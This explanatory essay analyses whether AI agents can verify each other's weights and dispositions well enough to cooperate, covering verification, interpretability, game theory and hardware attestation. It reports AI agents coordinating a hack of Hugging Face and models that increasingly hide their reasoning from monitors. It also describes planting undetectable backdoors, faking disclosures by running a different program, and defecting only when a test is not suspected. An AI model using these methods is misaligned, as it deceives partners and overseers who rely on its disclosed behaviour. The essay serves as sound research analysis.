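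Levine mentions a case from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The goal came from another AI agent. Someone who had inspected the agents' weights a week earlier could not have foreseen the attack without also knowing what messages the agents would receive. An AI can disclose its present instructions and memory, but not its future inputs. Its partner therefore needs to know how the network would respond to any input it might receive.

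A network's choices also depend a little on the computer that runs it. Computers round numbers, so programs that do the same arithmetic in a different order can get slightly different results. An annual competition for software that proves things about neural networks therefore checks proposed counterexamples with one fixed version of the software, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. An input on the boundary between two decisions could still produce a different decision on a different machine.

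### Formal verification

Formal verification means proving that a network has some property for every input in a specified set. Software called a verifier looks for an input in the set that violates the property, and it proves the property if it can show that no such input exists.

A standard test is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid collisions. Each has five inputs and 300 units in six layers. The first attempts to check ten properties of these networks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The 2026 competition allows just under two minutes for each check.

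The difficulty comes from the operation that each unit applies, which in many networks is ReLU. It leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Once someone fixes which units output zero, the network reduces to linear arithmetic, and proving things about it is easy. But 300 units allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Many of these can never occur, and good software rules out large groups at once, but no known method avoids exponential growth in running time in every case.

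The paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier showed that verifying properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, according to Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Nobody has a fast general method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of them.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle lists variables that can be true or false and conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether any choice of values meets every condition. In the network, each variable becomes an input x between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true.

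1. The quantity ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive everywhere in between. The network's first output adds this up over all the variables, so it is zero only if every variable is definitely true or definitely false.
2. For those definite values, the quantity 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) is 1 if the condition "a or b or not c" holds and 0 if it does not. The second output adds up such quantities, so it counts the conditions that hold.
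3. Now ask whether any input makes the first output zero and the second equal to the number of conditions. The answer is yes exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

A verifier that quickly answered every question about ReLU networks with a single hidden layer would therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. The competition includes 100 networks made from random puzzles of this type. The organizers know which half of the puzzles have solutions, so they can catch verifiers that make mistakes.

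Verifiers avoid checking every combination by calculating bounds. The simplest method tracks the range of each number through the network, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin show how this loses information. Let x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, let y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and let the output be y₁ + y₂. The output always equals 2x₁, so it lies between −2 and 2. But a method that uses only the ranges of y₁ and y₂, which are both −2 to 2, gives the output a range of −4 to 4. These losses grow quickly in deeper networks. When Vorobyov and Ilyushin used this method in two parts of one network, the calculated lower bound was off by about 6. With three such parts in a deeper network, it was off by almost 800.

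Better methods keep track of how the numbers depend on each other. If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem into cases, such as a particular unit being on or off, and calculates new bounds for each. Repeated splitting eventually settles the question, but each round can double the number of cases.

These methods have become very good at the questions in the competition. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 questions within the time limits, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182 others. But the networks and questions are far from those that a partner in an agreement would need to check.

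| Network in the 2026 competition | Weights | Inputs | What verifiers try to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | A safety condition holds over the whole range of states |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | Rewording a sentence does not change its class |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | The advice follows set rules in given situations |
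| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | Tiny changes in brightness do not change a picture's label |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | Small changes to chosen pixels do not change a picture's label |

VGG-16, which first entered the competition in 2022, is the largest network on the list, but some language models have thousands of times as many weights. The set of inputs matters at least as much as the number of weights, and the 18 questions about VGG-16 each concern slight changes to one picture. A promise to cooperate has to hold everywhere, so it is more like the safety certificates in the first row, which are for networks with at most six inputs.

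A proof about a network also requires a precise statement of the property to be proved. For a picture classifier, this takes a few lines of inequalities. To prove that an AI will honour a treaty, its partner would have to define a breach in terms of the numbers that enter and leave the network. Verification is still far from this. The proofs for sentence classifiers cover only a small network that sorts sentences, for example to recognize when someone is asking whether they are talking to a machine. They don't cover the large language model that first turns each sentence into a list of numbers.

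Two AIs that distrust each other also need a way to check the results from each other's verifiers. The verifier NeuralSAT came second in the 2025 competition described in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), but in 2026 it gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. One remedy is for verifiers to produce proofs that an independent program can check. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) works toward this, and the competition's organizers hope to require such proofs eventually.

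### Proofs built on an explanation of the network

A verifier of this kind works from the network's structure and weights without knowing how the network solves its task. Someone who did know might be able to write a much shorter proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Each model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. On average, the models got 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences right.

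The researchers worked out how the models pick the largest number. A transformer uses an operation called attention to set how much each item in the input contributes to the output. In these models, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one, so the largest number usually gets most of the attention. The model then copies whatever received the most attention.

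They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy. In each proof, they had to assume that any part of the model they had not explained lowers accuracy as much as possible.

| Method of proof | Arithmetic operations | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
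| Use the full explanation of the mechanism | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method works because, in a model this simple, correct answers on certain simpler sequences guarantee a correct answer on the full one. It cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The third method needs a sixteenth as many operations as the second, but its guarantee is much weaker. The models are just as accurate, but the proof can rule out fewer of the possible errors.

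Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "structureless noise", meaning the small irregularities that remained in the weights after they had accounted for the mechanism. In practice these mostly cancel out, but the proof has to cover the worst case, in which they all add up. If 100 errors of size 1 have random signs, their total is typically around 10, but the worst case is 100. In a network with many layers, each layer can magnify the worst case of the one before, until the proof guarantees nothing. The researchers suspect that there is often no short explanation of why the errors don't build up.

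An average compliance rate is also the wrong kind of guarantee for an agreement. A network that complied on 99.92% of 16.8 million possible inputs would still violate the agreement on about 13,000, and someone who wanted a violation could search for one of those inputs.

Later work has applied the same idea to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of reordering four objects. Researchers had disagreed about how these networks work, and turning each explanation into a proof let them compare the explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for such comparisons, since a more accurate explanation yields a shorter proof or a tighter guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) aims to automate the search for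 the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, with provable guarantees. These are advances in checking explanations, but the method can't help much with a network that nobody can explain.

### What interpretability can predict

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tried to explain fully how some small neural networks work. Its *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, which ARC trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. ARC has put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights but has not succeeded.

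That network reads ten numbers one at a time and answers correctly 95.3% of the time. It has 16 internal units, and the researchers could roughly explain what five of them do. One of the five stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other units are too densely connected to explain individually. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if someone could estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as well as by running it on random inputs, using the same amount of computation.

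This is a demanding standard, and a partner in an agreement may not need to understand everything. Partial understanding can explain particular mistakes even in much larger networks. The If Anyone Builds It website describes a demonstration from late 2024 in which the research lab Transluce asked a language model with about 8 billion weights whether 9.9 or 9.11 is bigger, and the model chose 9.11. Transluce had already recorded what kinds of text made each part of the model most active, and some of the parts most active during this question were associated with dates, Bible verses and the September 11 attacks. As a date or a verse, 9.11 comes after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those parts, the model gave the right answer.

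A partner could use such tools to look for signs that an AI was planning to cheat. But the researchers in this demonstration worked backwards from a known mistake, whereas an agreement requires predicting a betrayal that has not happened, in circumstances nobody has yet described. Yudkowsky applauded the demonstration but pointed out that knowing roughly what millions of parts are associated with is not the same as knowing everything that even one of them does.

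Interpretability researchers have openly acknowledged the limits of their understanding. In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz claimed that recent advances had solved the problem of AI's hidden reasoning. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false. Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, said in 2024 that the statement "we don't understand how neural networks work" was accurate. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the field has come between a fiftieth and a five-thousandth of the way it needs to go. They offer no calculation, and they had already concluded that AI development should stop.

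More recent work has extended some guarantees to language models, but only to small ones and only over narrow sets of inputs. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes an attempt to prove that findings about what happens inside a model on a single input also hold for similar inputs. It reports tests on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, with sets of five sentences that paraphrase each other. A finding that holds for all five is more robust than one about a single sentence, but it does not extend to new situations.

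According to Levine, investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied instead on transcripts in which the agents reasoned in words about how to carry it out. Such transcripts are becoming less reliable as evidence. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

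All this concerns explanations that people can understand, which an AI might not need. ARC's *Competing with sampling* seeks an algorithm that uses a network's structure to estimate its behaviour, whether or not anyone understands the result. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, by Christiano and others, reports a first success with a method that estimates a network's average output directly from its weights, without running the network. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of ordinary testing with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate the probability of events a hundred times rarer than those that testing could reliably detect with the same amount of arithmetic.

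A partner would worry about rare events. ARC argues that good estimates of this kind for the most advanced models should reveal an AI that behaves well throughout training while planning to act differently later. So far, the method works only on untrained networks, whose weights are random. Training creates the structure that makes a network useful, and the current method does not track that structure. ARC expects the problem to be much harder for trained networks.

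### Hidden triggers

The networks discussed so far are hard to read because training left them that way. A partner with a reason to deceive could deliberately make its network harder to read. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a company to train a network to approve or reject loans. The network does well in every test the bank runs, but the company has built in a secret trigger, or backdoor. For a fee, the company will tell any applicant how to get a loan by slightly changing the amount requested.

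The first construction works with any network and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a part that checks whether the input contains a valid signature, perhaps hidden in the last digits of its numbers. If the signature is there, the network gives whatever answer the company wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. Finding an input on which the two versions differ would mean forging a signature, so nobody without the key can feasibly do it by running the network.

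An inspector with the weights might still notice the part that checks signatures. The second construction hides the trigger even from someone with the weights, the training data and the random numbers used in training. The company follows the normal training procedure on the normal data, but it secretly chooses the supposedly random numbers that the procedure starts from. The numbers contain a pattern that lets anyone who knows it reverse the network's answer with a small change to the input, but they look random to everyone else.

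This stronger result covers only two simple kinds of network, random Fourier features and ReLU networks with a single hidden layer, both of which rely on random weights. Nobody has shown that it extends to networks like today's language models. It also depends on unproved assumptions that certain problems are hard. For random Fourier features, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions and also underlie some modern encryption. For the ReLU networks, the problem is like finding a group of people who all know each other, when someone has hidden the group in a huge random network of acquaintances.

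If the assumptions hold, the result rules out every efficient method of telling the two kinds of network apart, including any that a superintelligent AI might invent. Yudkowsky expects that advanced AIs will be able to reason about each other's code. He may be right about networks that nobody has tampered with, but he cannot be right about networks with triggers of this kind.

The result also makes it hard for an honest AI to prove that it has no trigger. Suppose an efficient program could examine an honest network of one of these two kinds and prove that it had no trigger. No such proof exists for a network with a trigger, so the program could tell the two apart, which the result rules out. An honest AI whose developer trained it in the normal way couldn't supply the proof either, because an inspector could also work out anything the developer could efficiently work out from the weights,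 data and random numbers. FairBot would therefore defect against the honest network as well as the one with a trigger.

Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways to make triggers harmless without finding them. The recipient could train the network a little more, but they show that triggers based on signatures can survive this. It could add random noise to each input, but this works only if it knows roughly how large a change the trigger requires, and a deceiver who expects the noise can plan around it. Or it could supply the random numbers for training itself and check that the training followed the agreed procedure. Two AIs that build a successor together could do this by generating the random numbers jointly, so that neither could control them, but it is too late to use this method on an AI that has already been trained.

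ARC's later paper, *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studies a formal notion of backdoors. For agreements between AIs, much depends on who controls the inputs. A backdoor does nothing until someone sends its trigger, so it would be hard to activate in a network that received only a few coarse numbers. A network that read ordinary messages would be much more exposed, because there are countless ways to hide a triggering signature in their wording.

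### Whether AI-written proofs change this

One reason to expect rapid progress is that AI systems now discover and prove new theorems, often with proofs that a computer can check, like those in Duclaux and colleagues' work on FairBot. AI has also begun to build verifiers. Over two months, two researchers had Anthropic's Claude write Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, and Ladner and colleagues list no incorrect answers for it there.

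If AIs can find proofs faster in mathematics, they might be able to do the same for proofs about each other's weights. But this helps only if there is a proof short enough to write down. Mathematicians mostly work on statements that take a few lines and that they suspect are true for a reason. A statement about a particular network contains all its weights, and it may be true only because billions of numbers happen to work out that way. A proof might then have to go through the cases one by one.

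Faster computers help little when every input must be checked. For the models that pick the largest number in a sequence, each additional number multiplies the work by more than 64, so a computer a million times faster could handle sequences only about three numbers longer.

If a network would break its promise on some input, that input is a short proof that it would, but there may be no short proof that a network would never break its promise. If some proof system had a short proof for every network that keeps its promise on all inputs, two classes of problems called NP and coNP would be the same. Most researchers who study these classes believe they are different. If the researchers are right, no improvement in AI will produce short proofs for every trustworthy network.

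This concerns the worst case, and a developer who wants others to trust a network can design it so that proofs about its behavior are short. Researchers already do this with image classifiers, though it makes them less accurate. The 2026 competition includes networks trained so that verifiers could prove that small changes to a picture would not change their answers. On a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, one of these networks classifies 57% correctly and has a proof for 35%, while networks trained purely for accuracy can exceed 95%. When the changes are a quarter as large, a similar network classifies 84% correctly and has a proof for 66%. Across six such networks, the winning verifier still ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 questions, with more than 16 minutes allowed for each.

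Another possibility is to write a network's weights instead of training them. *Spec2Weights* (2026) concerns certificates for networks that a language model writes from a specification. The language model has to output every weight, so this suits small networks with a narrow job, such as releasing a payment when both sides have met their obligations. Two large AIs could let such networks act for them, as with the readable negotiators proposed after Hotz's debate.

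## How much one agent must know about another

FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that the other agent will cooperate, and for most trained networks nobody can supply one. But people cooperate every day on much weaker evidence. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier worked out how weak that evidence can be and still support cooperation.

### Gauthier's threshold

Gauthier thought of people as translucent, meaning that others can judge their character better than by guessing but not with certainty. He asked whether such people do better as conditional cooperators, who cooperate with anyone who seems to be a conditional cooperator and defect against everyone else, or as defectors, who always defect. Let p be the probability that two conditional cooperators recognise each other, q the probability that a defector fools a conditional cooperator, and r the share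 of conditional cooperators in the population. With the usual payoffs, the average scores are as follows.

1. Two conditional cooperators get 3 points each if they recognise each other and 1 each if they don't, which averages 1 + 2p.
2. A conditional cooperator who meets a defector gets 0 if fooled and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 − q.
3. Since a share r of all meetings are with conditional cooperators, a conditional cooperator averages 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q overall.
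4. A defector gets 5 from each conditional cooperator it fools and 1 from everyone else, which averages 1 + 4rq.

Conditional cooperation therefore pays when 2rp is greater than 4rq + (1 − r)q. Dividing by 2rq gives Gauthier's threshold:

p/q > (5 − 1)/(3 − 1) + ((1 − r)/r) × (1 − 0)/(3 − 1)

The first term compares the gain from exploiting someone with the gain from cooperating. The second is the loss from being fooled, which matters more when defectors are more common.

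| Share of conditional cooperators | p/q must exceed | Highest tolerable q if p is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.06 | 44% |
| 50% | 2.5 | 36% |
| 10% | 6.5 | 14% |
| 1% | 51.5 | 1.7% |

In a population that is half conditional cooperators, defectors can fool the cooperators more than a third of the time and still do worse than them. The cooperators therefore need far less than proof of another agent's disposition. But the first few conditional cooperators in a population of defectors need to judge other agents very accurately. The formula also treats q as fixed, although every defector has a reason to improve its disguise.

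A language model could make this judgement for AIs. In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026), players write their strategies in ordinary English, and a language model reads both strategies and decides whether one player would share a sum of money with the other. Unlike a copy-matching program, the model can still judge a strategy that has been reworded, but it sometimes misreads a cooperative strategy as hostile.

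In a related model, players may notice each other's changes of plan. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) traces this model to work by Halpern and Pass. Suppose two players intend to cooperate and one considers defecting. If the other would notice with probability v and defect in response, defecting brings 5 − 4v points on average. That is less than the 3 points from mutual cooperation whenever v is above one half.

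### Running the other agent instead of reading it

Anyone who has a network's file can run it, even if nobody understands how it works. But two programs that simulate each other could go on doing so forever. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that avoids this by cooperating with a small probability ε without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

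When two of these programs meet, each simulation has a chance ε of being the last. The probability that a chain reaches n simulations is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. If ε is 0.1, the average chain has nine simulations, and fewer than one in a hundred reach 44. The last program in the chain cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players therefore always cooperate with each other, however small ε is.

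Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the two-instruction program for repeated games that copies the other player's last move. In the program he compares to it, the earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

A program that always defects gets 5 points when its opponent cooperates outright, which happens with probability ε, and 1 point otherwise. Its average score is 1 + 4ε, which is less than the 3 points it would get from mutual cooperation only if ε is below 1/2.

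Occasional defection is harder to deter. Suppose a program defects with a small probability d. Each defection gains it 2 points, because it gets 5 instead of 3. Its opponent sees a defection in simulation, and responds with one, with probability (1 − ε)d. But the simulation and the real game use separate random choices, so the response usually arrives when the cheat happens to be cooperating, and costs it 3 points. (A constant defector loses 4, falling from 5 to 1.) The exact average is

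3 + (2 − 3(1 − ε))d − (1 − ε)d²

which never exceeds 3 if ε is at most 1/3. With ε at 0.4, constant defection brings only 2.6 points, but defecting one time in six brings slightly more than 3. The formula covers any opponent that behaves the same way in simulation as in the real game, because only the frequency of its defections matters.

A small ε produces long chains of simulations. Filan (2026) called this a little wasteful in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, and Oesterheld answered that software could recognise the pattern and skip to the result. With the payoffs used here, the players could also set ε at 1/3, which would need only two simulations on average, but the program would then cooperate with a constant defector a third of the time.

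The method also works with some of the proof-based designs. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) proves that his program and FairBot cooperate. PrudentBot needs a small change, because it would otherwise defect against a program that sometimes cooperates with a defector.

Like FairBot, Oesterheld's program cooperates with opponents that cooperate unconditionally, so it gives up the 2 points it could gain by defecting. He told Filan that this may be wise against a sophisticated opponent, who could choose at random between submitting an unconditional cooperator and submitting a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. A program that exploits unconditional cooperators would lose the second program's cooperation. Filan was not fully persuaded, since in real tournaments some people simply write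 bad programs.

### When simulation has a price, or there are more than two players

Kovařík and colleagues ask what happens if only one side can simulate the other and has to pay for it. In their example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is thinking of letting an AI from a company called Bobble manage it. If all goes well, they split a profit of $50,000. But Bobble may have told the AI to take the whole $150,000. Alice can pay $7,000 to have the AI run in a test environment and see what it would do.

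Without the test, Alice would leave her money in the bank. With it, there is an equilibrium in which Bobble cheats 7% of the time and Alice tests the AI five times in six, otherwise trusting it blindly. On average, Alice gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000. A cheaper test would make Bobble more honest but wouldn't make Alice test more often, because she will skip the test only if her expected loss, with $100,000 at risk, is no greater than the cost of testing. If the test cost $1,000, Bobble would cheat 1% of the time.

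Some risk of betrayal remains as long as testing costs anything, but both sides are much better off. Kovařík and colleagues prove that cheap enough simulation makes this improvement possible whenever distrust of the simulated player is the only obstacle. The improvement is not guaranteed, because there is still an equilibrium in which Bobble usually cheats and Alice walks away.

With three players, Oesterheld's original program may never finish running. If each program simulates both of the others, every simulation can start two more, and with ε at 0.1, at least eight chains in nine would never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below ε determines the number of levels of simulation, so every branch stops at the same depth.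 They prove that programs of this kind can support essentially every agreement that copy-matching programs can.

Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying only on simulation cannot sustain full cooperation in some games without a shared list of random numbers. In one example, three pirates can take 10 gold pieces each, or one can take 14 and leave the others with nothing. The other two can hold a thief to 9, but only if both hire a lawyer. If each pirate's program uses its own random numbers, one victim's simulation may show the theft while the other's does not, and one lawyer alone has no effect.

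### Cooperation based on similarity

To cooperate with another agent, an agent may need to know only a single number about it. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld and colleagues consider agents that learn only how different they are from each other. Such agents can cooperate with similar agents and defect against the rest. An agent that becomes more inclined to defect then also becomes less similar to its partner and loses the partner's cooperation.

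In the simplest example, each player submits a threshold, and its agent cooperates if the measured difference between the agents is at or below that threshold. The measured difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each agent. If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so the measured difference never exceeds 1 and both agents always cooperate.

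A player who wants to defect more often has to submit a lower threshold, which opens a gap. In the researchers' version of the dilemma, a lone defector gets 4 points, and the partner's response is enough to make lowering the threshold unprofitable. Here a lone defector gets 5 points, so the partner's response is not enough, but it would be if the measurement counted the gap twice. The table shows what happens to a player who lowers the threshold from 1 to 0.9.

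| How the measurement counts the gap | This player defects | Partner defects | This player's average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once | 20% | 10% | 3.08 |
| Twice | 30% | 20% | 2.94 |

The reason is the same as for Oesterheld's simulating program. An agent gains 2 points each time it defects and loses 3 each time its partner defects in response, so the partner must respond to at least two-thirds of the defections to remove the gain from cheating.

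Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, with a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support every agreement that full access to the other agent's code can. They also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way. In their game, cooperating is itself a complicated task. Each network produces a function, and its score depends on how close both networks' functions are to one that represents cooperation and one that represents defection. Each network scores −1 if both fully cooperate and −5 if both defect.

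Pairs of networks took turns learning to do better against each other. In 26 runs that began with untrained networks, the pairs generally ended in mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well both against its own copy and against random networks. Of these pairs, 26 settled into partial cooperation, and the average score across all 28 was about −2.77. This result is encouraging but fragile, because the networks had cooperated almost fully before they were paired and quickly became less cooperative afterward. They also received an honest but noisy measurement, which rivals outside a laboratory might struggle to obtain.

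### Copies of one model

Two copies of one model are the easiest case. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, define similarity as the probability that the other agent would make the same change of plan as you. With the payoffs used here, cooperation is stable if that probability is at least two-thirds. For exact copies it is 1, and they can confirm that they are copies by comparing files, without understanding the weights. This doesn't reveal either agent's weights, because the other already has them.

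Exact copies are less common than they might seem because, as Kundu and colleagues point out, the two agents need the same underlying model, the same rounding of its weights, the same surrounding software and the same instructions. Two rival companies that rent the same model would give it different instructions, and those differences might matter more than everything the agents share.

Identical agents don't necessarily cooperate, either, since both may be defectors. Douglas Hofstadter argued in the 1980s that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, because whatever one decides, the other will decide too. Others reply that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so defecting still brings more points. Language models seem to differ here too. Kundu and colleagues told nine models how similar they were to their opponent. When told the similarity was 100%, six always cooperated,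 but GPT 5.4 mini always defected. A developer can avoid the dispute by training the model to cooperate with its copies, since the developer is just choosing between a design that scores 3 points and one that scores 1.

### Partners that suspect a trial run

Everything said so far about simulation assumes that an AI behaves the same way in a simulation as it does when the stakes are real. Kovařík and colleagues state this assumption explicitly and warn that it may be hard to satisfy as situations become more complicated and AIs more capable.

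In Cooper and colleagues' model, a program cannot tell a simulation from the real game, because it receives only the other programs' code and a list of random numbers, which look the same in both. A working AI system receives much more, such as messages, web pages, the date and account balances, and whoever tests it in a simulation has to fake all of these.

Suppose a cheat cooperates whenever it recognises a trial, defects otherwise, and never mistakes the real game for a trial. Against Oesterheld's program with ε at 0.1, it comes out ahead if it recognises more than four trials in nine. It can also profit from much weaker evidence. For example, if a website responds slowly in 20% of real encounters but only 10% of trials, a cheat that defects only when it notices a slow response averages about 3.11 points. With rare clues, a cheat gains by defecting if the clue is more than 1.35 times as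 common in real encounters as in trials. A trial therefore has to imitate the real game extremely well. A hidden trigger is the worst case, because the AI's owner can choose to send it only in real encounters.

In Gauthier's terms, an AI that can tell when it is being tested has a higher q, the probability that a cooperator fails to recognize a defector and is exploited. This can push p/q, where p is the probability that two cooperators recognize each other and cooperate, below the threshold at which cooperation is worthwhile.

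Similarity scores have the same weakness if they come from tests. Kundu and colleagues calculated some of their scores by comparing models' answers to moral dilemmas, personality questions and exam questions. A deceptive model could give the same answers as an honest one and still act differently later. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 also cooperated at high scores even when the researchers said that the scores came from random coin tosses or die rolls, which are no evidence of similarity.

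Mutual knowledge is most reliable between exact copies, because they can compare files instead of testing each other's behavior. If one copy would cheat when it thought nobody was testing it, so would the other, and each can learn this by examining itself. But the comparison has to include their instructions and memory, and an owner can still send one copy a private message afterwards, which could make the two behave differently.

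If a program can control the stakes, such as money in a shared account, the partner could keep the AI from telling a test from the real decision. It could run the AI ten times, then pick one run at random to count and inspect the other nine before making its own move. The AI could not tell which run was real because the partner would not have picked one yet. This would not work for a promise not to attack next year, because a program could not control whether the AI kept it.

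### The cost of handing over a copy

To run an AI in a realistic trial, the partner needs a working copy of it, including its instructions and memory. The partner could then use the copy for its own work, search it for secrets, or test millions of messages on it to find one that makes it concede. It could keep doing this after the deal ended. Given these risks, Hotz's reluctance to share his source code in a negotiation was reasonable.

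Kovařík and colleagues give an example in which the possibility of simulation prevents a profitable deal. Two people can start a business that would earn each of them 100. One of them would protect the profits with a four-letter password. The other would never risk a guess, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong one means jail. But if the other could learn the password by simulating its owner with little effort, the owner would foresee the theft and refuse to start the business. Both would therefore be better off if simulation took too much effort to be worthwhile.

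When one side's gain is always the other's loss, only the side that simulates the other can benefit from the simulation. Oesterheld mentions trading programs, which their owners usually keep secret for this reason. Two AIs that are partners in one matter and rivals in another would each have to weigh the benefit of a deal against the risk of everything else a copy of itself would reveal.

A similarity score reveals far less, but somebody has to examine both agents to calculate it, and both sides have to trust the result. Alternatively, each AI's owner could keep the copy on its own machine and let the partner send in situations and see only the decisions. That would protect the weights, but the partner would have to trust the owner about which AI was answering.

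## Whether a disclosure can be trusted

An owner who keeps an AI's weights private can have one AI answer a partner's questions and put a different one in charge of the money. Handing over the weights doesn't solve this, because the partner still can't see which file the owner's machines are running. Outside a program game, no rule ensures that the disclosed program is the one that acts, so the two sides need some other guarantee.

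### How to fake a disclosure

The simplest way for an AI system to fake a disclosure is to show its partner one program and run another. A more careful system would also keep the disclosed program running to answer the partner's questions, while a second program made the decisions. More questions would not expose the fraud, because the disclosed program would be describing itself truthfully.

A cheat can also disclose the program it is really running but keep a second copy, or a different AI, on machines the partner doesn't know about. Or it can retrain the AI or give it new instructions after the deal is done.

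Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes that an AI might secretly change something in its surroundings before rebuilding itself so that others can read it. For example, it could arrange for a rented server to send it a certain message next year, then delete its memory of doing so. An inspector would find no plan to cheat in the AI, even though the message would still arrive.

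Most remedies for these frauds use a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a file that can be used to identify it. Changing one weight out of billions produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a feasible way to make two files with the same one. A partner that has studied a network can therefore recognise it later from its 256-bit hash. It is harder to show that a running machine is using that network, and to show which instructions and memory are also shaping what the AI does.

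### What a chip can sign

Attestation is evidence, usually from hardware, that a given machine is running a given program. It typically works as follows.

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip and vouches for the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the chip's signatures.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of the software it loads.
3. The partner sends a random number, so that the owner can't reuse an old report.
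4. The chip signs the fingerprint and the random number.
5. The partner checks the signature, then compares the fingerprint with that of the program it has read.

The program can also create a new signing key when it starts and include the public half in the report. Anything later signed with that key comes from that program. If the owner shuts the program down and starts another, the new one won't have the key.

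Large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs). *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) examines how one of these, NVIDIA's H100, protects programs and signs reports. NVIDIA burns an identity key into each chip during manufacture, and the chip signs its reports with a key derived from that identity. But the GPU can't protect a program alone. It works with a sealed area on an Intel or AMD processor, and anyone who breaks into that area can undermine the GPU's protection too. Gu and colleagues also found the system hard to inspect, because NVIDIA keeps most of the relevant software secret and publishes few details.

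The partner therefore has to trust at least two chipmakers, including their factories and unpublished software. It may also rely on them to check the reports. Intel, for example, runs a service that checks the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA. Two companies in the same country might accept this arrangement, but an AI whose rival had influence over a chipmaker would have good reason not to.

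Confidential computing on GPUs has improved quickly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that NVIDIA's H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the links between GPUs. The links matter because an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with 671 billion one-byte weights needs at least nine H100s. NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts the links, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes protection for a model's weights, prompts and outputs across several GPUs.

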